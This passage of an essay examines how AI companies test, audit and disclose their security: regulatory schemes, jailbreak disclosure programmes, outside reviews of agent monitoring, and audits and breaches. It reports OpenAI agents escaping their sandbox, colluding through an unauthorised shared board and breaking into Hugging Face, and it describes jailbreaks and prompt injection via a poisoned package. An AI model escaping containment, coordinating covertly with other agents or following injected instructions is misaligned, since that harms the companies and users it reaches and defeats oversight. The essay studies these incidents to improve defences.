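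The essay also cites Anthropic's own lapses in the spring of 2026. In March, a badly configured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. These mistakes are embarrassing for a company that claims to resist organised criminals, but none involved a reported theft of weights, which a company may guard far better than its website. The April breach is the most worrying, because attackers often get in through a supplier, and SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company.

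The essay is strongest on models that companies use only internally. Some of these have no trained refusals, because researchers need to measure what the model could do without them. Others are trained to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. Someone who stole one of these models wouldn't have to remove the safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached its "Critical" danger threshold or is likely to, even if the company never releases it. The essay objects that a company may never evaluate some internal models against the threshold, and that others may be more dangerous than the public model without being clearly Critical. It proposes that companies list all their internal models, assess each one, and protect the riskier ones at about SL4.

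Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that new AI abilities don't require new kinds of security practice, and listed penetration testing, red-teaming and access controls among the foundations. His organisation represents the largest developers, who would benefit if lawmakers agreed. He is probably right about SL2 and much of SL3, which consist largely of familiar measures carried out thoroughly. His view is harder to reconcile with the higher levels, because RAND thinks that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state, and that some of the necessary hardware has yet to be developed.

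SL4 would ban phones near sensitive systems, give the security team a veto over product decisions, and probably rule out popular machine-learning software because it depends on too much outside code. A company that did this alone would work more slowly than its rivals. This helps explain the lag, and is a reason for someone other than the company to decide how strong an attacker it must be able to resist.

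### How central banks test financial firms

Financial regulators have run similar tests for more than a decade. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test whether banks and other important financial firms could withstand realistic attacks. The firm and its supervisors first agree which services matter most, such as making payments. Threat-intelligence specialists then study who would want to attack the firm and how. Testers carry out attack scenarios based on the specialists' report against the firm's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the test.

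The bank pays for the work, but it can't simply choose to be tested against a weak attacker or hire a cheap tester. The attack scenarios must be based on the threat intelligence, and the supervisors take part throughout. CREST, an industry body, accredits the firms that provide the intelligence and the testing. Afterwards the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisors.

TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank and national central banks introduced in 2018, works in much the same way. A test manager from a public authority follows each exercise and checks that it meets the rules. The bank must show that the testers it hires meet set requirements on experience and independence, because no single European body accredits them all. Since January 2025, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms has required firms that the authorities select to run such tests, normally every three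 years. The attack itself must last at least twelve weeks.

If the testers get stuck, TIBER-EU allows the few insiders who know about the exercise to give them a "leg-up", such as a working login. Without it, a bank with strong outer defences would learn nothing about its inner ones. But the report must record the help, or readers will think the testers broke in by themselves. The testers and defenders later go through the attack together so the defenders can see what they missed.

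Neither scheme has a pass mark. The purpose is to find out how the bank would fare in an attack and improve its defences, and each bank faces different scenarios, so a pass at one wouldn't mean the same as a pass at another. A pass mark would also give the bank a reason to argue for easier scenarios and a narrower scope. A supervisor who has read the results can still insist on repairs. But without a pass mark, an outsider who hears that a bank has completed a test can't tell how well it did.

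AI companies could borrow most of this. A public authority could choose the attacker, approve the testers and see the full result, rather than relying on an invented pass mark for "SL4", which would be easy to game. It is difficult to find an authority with enough skilled staff and the power to require such tests.

### What the rules require

A law can require a company to test its security, report the results to a regulator, or publish them. Current rules on AI combine these three duties in different ways.

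The EU has the most detailed rules on security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15.

A company that signs must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to resist, which must include malicious insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The company must also consider other likely attackers, but it isn't explicitly required to plan for a foreign intelligence agency. So the company chooses which attackers to prepare for, which CBEST tries to prevent. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because stealing it would gain an attacker little.

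The code requires testing but leaves companies some discretion. Signatories promise periodic tests of staff integrity. They also promise frequent red-teaming of their networks and buildings, and bug bounties for public-facing systems, both "as appropriate" to the risk. They need regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large developer with a good security team could argue that its own staff are enough. RAND, by contrast, wants an outside test from SL2 upwards, however good the company's own staff are.

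The code is stricter about requiring outside tests of the model than of the company's network. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. There is no good reason for this difference, since a company's staff may overlook faults in their own network as easily as faults in their own model.

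The code's duty to report is firmer. By the time a model goes on sale, the EU's AI Office should have a report describing the Security Goal, the measures taken to meet it, and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more working days if the company first sends an interim report. The company can't black out passages unless national security law requires it, and it must attach any available reports from outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality agreements. It may send all this through a secure channel, so this duty doesn't require it to publish anything.

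Regulators also need people who can judge what they receive. When the European Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and for changes to recruitment rules so that it could compete for technical specialists.

California's SB 53, by contrast, requires publication. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside assessors. They may leave out details that would endanger their security or reveal trade secrets. The law doesn't require them to test their defences or hire anyone to attack their systems, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest practices. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

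The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor might ask for a red-team exercise, or might only read the company's policies and interview its staff.

### What certificates test

Customers who ask for proof of security usually get a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and many AI companies have both.

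A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more useful because the accountant also checks samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left and check that the company closed their accounts on time. This catches lapses that attackers do exploit, but the accountant doesn't try to log in with an old account. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way for a company to check its own controls, but don't require it.

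ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies that a company has identified its risks, chosen controls to deal with them, and keeps reviewing both. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks every year. The company must justify any standard controls it leaves out, but it decides which risks it can accept, so it could knowingly accept the risk of an attack by a foreign state and still be certified.

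Both documents cover only the systems in their stated scope. A certificate for a chatbot sold to businesses may not cover the cluster where the company trains its next model. A customer should read the scope first, then ask whether anyone has recently tried to break in, who chose the target, and whether the defenders noticed.

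## What AI companies publish and what they hold back

A customer who asks an AI company whether it has had a recent penetration test may get anything from no answer to the testers' full report. How much the company discloses determines what the customer can check.

### From silence to the software itself

When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concedes that the company may have run tests and kept the results to itself. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tested badly, well or not at all.

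A company or its testers may say only that a test took place. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their developers' precautions, announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new flaws. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff saw only a redacted copy. METR published more detailed findings in May. Readers of a bare announcement can confirm with the tester that the work happened and how long it took, but not how bad the flaws were.

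Business customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can often see a summary letter. Suppliers typically keep these letters in a trust portal, a website that also holds their certificates and audit reports. The customer can check the date, the testing firm, and whether the test covered the product they are buying. But the agreement usually stops customers from sharing the letter, so the public can't compare different suppliers' letters.

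Some companies publish how many flaws testers found and what kinds they were. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and described what an attacker could have done with them and how often the attack worked. Readers can judge from this how serious the flaws were, and CAISI could object publicly if the account were wrong. Readers still can't repeat the attack or tell whether OpenAI chose its most flattering example.

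Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report, which describes the dangers the company sees in its models and how it controls them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on a version that included those passages. Readers of the public version can follow the argument and look for weak steps, but they have to trust someone else about the missing evidence.

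A full report with fix status gives every finding, its evidence and the result of the fix review. Even a short record of what the client changed is useful. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed, but OpenAI had implemented only eight of the 17 recommendations overall. These counts are much more informative than the statement that OpenAI had "acted on the review", which would also have been true.

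Finally, a company can release the software itself. In October 2024 Apple published parts of the source code for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features, and let researchers run the servers' software on their own computers. Outsiders could then look for flaws without relying on a report that Apple had paid for, though they still couldn't test Apple's staff or the buildings that house the servers. DeepSeek published no tests of its V3.2 model, but anyone can download the weights and test the model themselves.

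### What six developers make public

AI companies publish far more about tests of their models than about tests of the systems where they build and store those models. The table lists some of the public information on outside scrutiny of those systems, along with relevant reports from the companies themselves.

| Developer | What the public can read | What stays private or unknown |
|---|---|---|
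| OpenAI | A broad summary of an outside review of its agent monitoring (October 2026) | The 61-page report and any redactions from the summary |
| Anthropic | METR's account of its attack on monitoring and security systems (March and May 2026); risk reports with some redactions | The 26-page report |
| Google | METR's pooled assessment of four companies (2026); an outside firm's report on one service, which Google paid for | METR's private findings on Google |
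| Meta | METR's pooled assessment (2026); a security firm's audit of the AI service in WhatsApp | METR's private findings on Meta |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Its own claim in 2025 to be secure against attackers who don't work for a state | The evidence for that claim |
| DeepSeek | The V3.2 system card, which mentions no safety tests; the model's weights | Whether anyone has tested its servers |

Most of the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are about how the companies monitor their own AI agents. This monitoring is part of security, because an agent with an engineer's permissions can do as much damage as a malicious engineer. But these entries don't show whether an outsider could reach the model weights. The companies may share more with business customers through their trust portals, though typically only about the products those customers buy.

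The companies also differ in what they let outsiders report and then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which covered conventional flaws such as a way into other users' accounts. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, which have no space to describe how an attack works. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

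Smaller companies are often no better. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Anthropic has different disclosure rules for two kinds of jailbreak. Participants in its bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons need its consent to disclose any they find, even after it has fixed them. Its newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking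 abilities. The rules may also differ because details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to publish. That danger would justify keeping the prompts secret, but hardly a ban on saying that a jailbreak existed and no longer works.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring system

Hired testers also need permission to publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which let testers publish non-commercial research if OpenAI approves it in writing first. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy. The contracts treat a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI hasn't released that version by the proposed publication date, so results from a prototype can stay confidential even after a later version is released. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for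 trade secrets.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, one from each, examine the internal system that monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI employees, using OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities that could have weakened the company's control over its agents.

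OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. It appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended. They had also agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary. In some earlier evaluations, the testers could independently disclose such redactions, but this time they couldn't. Readers therefore don't know whether OpenAI removed a server's name, a whole class of flaw, or nothing.

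OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review covered the system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. By October, the public had a general account of an older system and OpenAI's claim that the current one was better.

These terms have a reasonable defence. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the reviewers said they had not designed the pilot to make the monitoring fully transparent to the public. AI companies also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival, and a company that expected full publication might not have let anyone in. But that doesn't explain why there was no fix review. The researchers could have repeated their attacks in September and reported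 the result in one sentence of the summary, without revealing anything more about how the system works.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They mainly assess whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, not whether a hacker could break in. Each assessor has different publication terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's, which are better than those of the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

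Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

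Critics say the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

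The critics are right that access matters as much as the right to publish, because Apollo can't warn readers about a document it never knew existed, even though it can flag a passage that OpenAI has redacted.

### The government exercise whose report never appeared

Organisations other than AI companies also hold results back. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a company that tests AI. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a system that generates video avatars, a platform for building AI models, and a security product meant to protect AI systems. Representatives of the companies attended.

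The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems leaked personal data or helped with cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI, and participants found some of its categories too vague to use.

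The organisers finished a report, but NIST never released it. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies was already very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected the new administration disliked the report's connection with diversity policies. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed. The evidence that the report went unpublished is stronger, because a participant says so in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), which dates the decision to January 2025.

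The number 139 is hard to interpret without the report because it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how many of the methods were variants of one another, or how many the companies later blocked. The companies at the conference could learn about their own flaws, but developers of other models with the same weakness, in Gujarati for example, had to wait to learn of it from a magazine article published ten months after the exercise.

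None of the reported reasons for withholding the document involved the risk of helping attackers, so removing the dangerous details would probably not have led to its publication. It would have been better to agree on a publication date, and on who could change it, before the exercise, when nobody knew whether the results would be embarrassing.

### Ways to publish safely

The simplest precaution is to delay publication until the company has fixed the flaw. This works well for flaws in a company's own servers. OpenAI had already repaired ChatGPT Agent when it described the two flaws that CAISI found, so the details were of little use to attackers. Waiting works less well for a jailbreak, whose variants can take months to block. If a model's weights are public, waiting for a fix could mean never publishing, because the developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people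 have already downloaded.

Coordinated disclosure solves this with a deadline, so no single supplier can suppress a finding indefinitely. The finder tells the owner privately and gives them a limited time, often a few months, before publishing. In the meantime, the finder can warn others who have the same flaw. If the parties can't agree, an intermediary can help, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software since 1988.

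Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that jailbreak bounties depart from this bargain because their confidentiality agreements have no end date. It is also unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI may tell Anthropic that the same method works on Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allow researchers to inform governments and other affected developers at once, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has an interest in how this market develops, but he would also gain from staying on good terms with the companies he criticises.

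Companies can publish test results earlier if they leave out the exploit steps. For example, a report could state that text hidden in a calendar invitation made an assistant send out private files in 30 of 100 trials, that the attacker needed no login, and that the same attack failed in all 100 trials after the repair. It would leave out the wording of the invitation. Customers could still judge the harm, the reliability of the attack and the quality of the fix. Leaving out the wording gives less protection when the general idea is the hard part, because a skilled attacker can work out the rest.

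In September 2025 UK AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC, on how far the disclosure methods used for software can work for AI safeguards. The two bodies started from the NCSC's existing advice on handling reports of software flaws and drew on UK AISI's experience as a judge in a Gray Swan competition. Professional Security reports that they suggested principles for safeguard bypass bounty programmes and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. Disclosure programmes matter for people who want to report a problem without joining a competition for money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought that the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could help, as disclosure helps secure ordinary software.

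Longpre and colleagues (2025) made a broader proposal that covers any kind of flaw in general-purpose AI. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes the proposal as having three parts. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report, so that the recipient could reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it was. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts, since many companies' terms of use now discourage outside testing. A central body would track known flaws and what developers were doing about them.

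*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool meant to send one report to everybody who needs it. When it launched in July 2026, it delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to accept them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts at the CERT Coordination Center will review FLARE-AI reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a number in the public catalogue, like the one EchoLeak has. The tool can't force a company to respond, and it doesn't by itself protect the person reporting a flaw from being sued.

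Pooling results across companies hides which one has a particular weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it monitored them. In its trends report of December 2025, UK AISI found that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that the level of protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

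Pooled results are useful to a government that wants to know the state of the industry, but not to a customer choosing between suppliers. They also hide little when the group is small. If a report shows that three of four companies failed a test, the one that passed knows that all its rivals failed. A scheme with more members would avoid this. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, proposed a confidential channel for reporting security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance would analyse what it received and notify those concerned.

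A company can also let a third party see everything and say publicly whether the published version is fair. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. The company gives up little secrecy this way, and readers get an outside opinion on what was redacted, which the summer review at OpenAI did not provide.

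The arrangement works only if the third party is competent, free to object and able to keep secrets. METR's reviewers of Anthropic's report checked an argument that Anthropic had written, which is easier than finding a danger the company had overlooked. An organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies is also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

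## What the published results show about security

The audits that AI companies pay for and publish mostly report subtle weaknesses in carefully built systems. Uninvited researchers tend to find simpler mistakes, such as a database with no password. Real intruders exploit both kinds of flaw. Each piece of evidence covers only some companies, and only parts of them, so none measures how secure AI companies are in general.

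### The audits of Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute is a Google cloud service that runs the company's Gemini models on data from people's phones, such as messages and photos. Google designed it so that nobody except the user should be able to read the data, not even Google's administrators. In 2025 Google hired NCC Group, a security firm, to review the system. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants worked on it remotely, mostly between April and September, and the firm published the results in November.

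*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) divides 100 person-days of work into four parts. The consultants spent 21 days on the overall architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation (the process by which a server proves which software it is running), and 44 on other components. They spent the remaining 15 writing and reviewing the public report, so publication itself took substantial work.

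Google excluded from the scope the phone apps that use the service and the platform, based on AMD processors, that is meant to stop an administrator from reading a server's memory. The second exclusion matters more because even good encryption between the servers would not protect the user if an administrator could read that memory. NCC's conclusions therefore hold only if the platform works as intended.

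The consultants mostly read design documents, source code and settings. They did not try to break into the live service, so this was a thorough design review rather than a penetration test in the usual sense. They recommended that Google have the running system tested as well.

In places NCC also had to rely on what Google showed it. When a program crashes, it can leave behind a copy of whatever was in its memory, which here might include private messages. NCC lacked permission to check this directly, so Google crashed three programs while the consultants watched on a shared screen. They saw no such copies, but couldn't confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. They also quickly reviewed more than 370 connections between the service and other Google systems, often with little background on what each one did, though NCC claims full coverage of everything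 in scope in the same part of the report.

NCC recorded 11 findings: three medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker overload a program by sending it too much data. (The report's summary describes the risk of this kind of disruption as low, so anyone who reads only the summary gets a milder impression.)

The third medium finding is a possible timing attack. Before a phone sends a request, it gets a token from a Google server that checks whether the phone is genuine. It then sends the request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google. But a Google insider who could see when a phone fetched its token and when a request arrived might guess that the two belong together. The guess is almost certainly right if only one phone fetches a token at that moment, but almost worthless if a thousand do.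 Google replied that the service has enough users to hide each of them. NCC agrees that heavy use makes the attack much harder, but still considers timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, partly because a lone insider could try one with little chance of detection.

Google and the relay company could defeat the relay altogether if they worked together, because they could then link any request to the person who sent it. NCC thought this was most likely to happen through a court order. The consequences for the user would be serious, so the finding's low rating, informational, reflects how unlikely NCC considered such cooperation.

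The report lists all 11 findings as "Reported", which means only that NCC told Google about them. Google said it was working on the two overloading flaws and had already acted on some of NCC's smaller recommendations. But the report includes no check of any fixes, so a reader in November 2025 could not tell from it whether Google had repaired the flaws.

NCC's overall verdict was favourable. It concluded that Google had protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still extract their data because it makes the chips and runs the system that decides which servers to trust. NCC considers that unavoidable with current technology. The verdict is good evidence about the design of one service, but not about whether an intruder could steal Gemini's weights, which NCC was not asked to investigate.

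In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced that the service would be able to remember users' information. The earlier version erased everything at the end of each task, which NCC had counted among the service's protections. The new version will encrypt the stored information and keep the keys only on the user's devices. The 2025 review therefore doesn't cover this memory, which may now be the most sensitive part of the system.

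Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a page from a security firm about a different Google project, also lists a newer audit, dated September 2026, of Private AI Compute's memory feature. This is presumably the independent audit mentioned in Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), which says that Google published the results but doesn't name the auditor or report any findings.

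### Pooled results from Cobalt

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes combined results from its customers' tests. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* describes Cobalt's 2026 report, which draws on five years of tests and a survey of 455 security managers and practitioners. Cobalt's testers rated about one in three findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with about one in eight in other systems.

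The high-risk share can be higher for AI systems even if they have no more serious flaws, because it also depends on how many minor flaws a test finds. If a test of an ordinary website finds one serious flaw and seven minor ones, and a test of a chatbot finds one serious flaw and two minor ones, the high-risk share is one in eight for the website and one in three for the chatbot. The difference could also come from the ratings, since testers have less experience judging AI flaws and the rating scales fit those flaws badly. But the gap has lasted for two years, and AI products have the flaws of ordinary software as well as their own, so at least part of the gap is probably real.

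Cobalt's customers had resolved only 38.4 per cent of the serious findings in their AI systems, the lowest rate for any kind of system it tracks. Cobalt attributes this to a shortage of people who understand both security and AI, the immaturity of most AI projects, and fixes that often depend on the company that supplied the model. The rate may also be low because many of these customers have only recently begun testing their AI systems and have had less time to fix the findings.

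The rate had nearly doubled in a year, which is encouraging, but so had the median time to close a serious AI finding. Help Net Security interprets the longer time as a sign that companies are tackling harder problems, but the companies may instead be working through a backlog. A flaw that has been open for a year counts toward the median only once it is closed, so clearing old flaws can raise the median. Among Cobalt's customers generally, the best close a high-risk finding in about ten days, while the slowest take an average of 249 days.

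The survey gives a reason to doubt what companies say about their repairs. More than half of the security leaders said their organisations consistently met their repair deadlines, but only about one in seven of the practitioners agreed. Leaders may be looking at a summary of deadlines met, while practitioners see the work still to do. A customer who is told that a supplier has fixed everything should ask whether the testers checked the fixes.

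Cobalt gains if companies believe AI is risky and needs more testing. Its customers are also mostly firms that add AI to their products, such as a retailer with a new chatbot, and not developers of the most advanced models. Its figures therefore can't show how much faster, if at all, OpenAI or Google repair their systems than these firms do.

### What uninvited researchers found

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's chatbot had become popular around the world, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An automated scan could have caught the mistake. DeepSeek quickly closed the database after Wiz reported it.

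Later that year, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to 50 leading private AI companies and reported that 65 per cent of them had leaked some, mostly passwords and keys that programmers had left in code by accident. A key may open a test account that nobody uses or a store of private models, so the percentage doesn't show how much damage a thief could have done. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or received no reply. Wiz sells tools for finding such leaks, but its result is harder to dismiss than a single embarrassing discovery because it searched a fixed list of companies.

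NCC reported no errors like these in its review of Google, partly because Google is a large company with a good security team. NCC also examined a single service that Google had built to withstand outside scrutiny, whereas Wiz looked for anything the companies had left exposed. Basic mistakes tend to occur in old servers, test databases and personal code folders, which a client may forget to include in a test's scope. But searching from outside would not have revealed the timing weakness in Google's relay. Companies need both paid tests and uninvited searches because the two find different flaws.

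*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives a harsher example from smaller AI companies, which run models for others and promise, much as Google does, that special hardware keeps prompts secret. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore reported planting fake passwords in prompts sent to AI providers to see whether anybody used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which sells only hardware-protected services. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also had to break in through Phala's monitoring system, which the hardware didn't protect.

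Attackers also broke into NEAR AI, another of these providers, in early November. NEAR ran its models with a third-party program and had left one of the program's control functions without a password, even though the function could run code sent to it. A separate flaw in NEAR's own software let requests from the internet reach that function.

A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR's service, had been publishing reviews of NEAR's software since July. In August it noted the missing password, and in September it noted that only one piece of NEAR's software kept outsiders away. But by its own account it missed both steps the attacker used, because it didn't realise that the function could run code or that the software in front of it had a hole. A reader of those reviews would have learned of some of the weaknesses behind the attack up to two months early, but would have had little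 reason to worry about them.

Miller says that apart from one audit of a shared component in 2025, nobody had professionally audited the software behind these services. The services are therefore a poor guide to the largest AI companies, but they show that good protective hardware is of little use if it is left switched off or the software inside it is badly configured.

### Test results and real breaches

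When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they tested both companies' defences more severely than a hired firm normally would.

*OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the models got past the package-installing software meant to contain them, gained higher permissions, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. The barriers behind that software therefore failed too. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that OpenAI had also failed to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

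A conventional test might not have found the flaw in the package software, since nobody knew about it. But testers could have started from a machine inside the closed environment and tried to reach the internet. Tests of European banks allow this kind of help when the testers get stuck. This could have exposed the weak inner barriers without anyone having to find the flaw that let the models through the outer one.

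The early account of how the attack was detected was more favorable to OpenAI than the later one. In July, OpenAI said that its security team had first noticed unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had then detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers. According to reports published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI noticed the activity but didn't connect it with the attack. For Hugging Face, though, the important date is 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

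Hugging Face responded better, and had begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with the help of its own open-source AI models before it spoke with OpenAI. OpenAI then tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its work, and reported the flaw to the maker of the package software.

Breaches at other companies also tend to start in places that product audits leave out. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes an attack on a software company through a programmer's AI assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. Once the programmer accepted it, the attacker stole login tokens and released a program that copied itself across about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, taking secrets and source code. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's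 own packages, which infected a second employee. Mandiant also responded to many attacks in March in which a criminal group stole credentials for AI services, sometimes using prompt injection against coding assistants.

An accurate audit of the software company's product could still have missed the risk to its programmers. In Cobalt's survey, respondents blamed 44 per cent of confirmed AI security incidents on employees' use of unapproved AI tools, which a tester attacking an approved product would never see. However, breach reports are also selective. Mandiant knows mainly about intrusions that somebody noticed, and the undetected theft of a model might not appear in anyone's statistics.

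### What a clean report proves

When testers report no serious flaws in a system, how much safer a customer should feel depends on how common such flaws are in similar systems and how often this kind of test finds them.

For illustration, suppose that 70 of every 100 comparable systems have a serious flaw, and that a test finds it 60 per cent of the time. The test catches 42 of the flawed systems and misses 28. If testers never raise false alarms, the 30 sound systems also get clean reports. That makes 58 clean reports, 28 of them for systems with a serious flaw:

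28 ÷ (28 + 30) = 48 per cent

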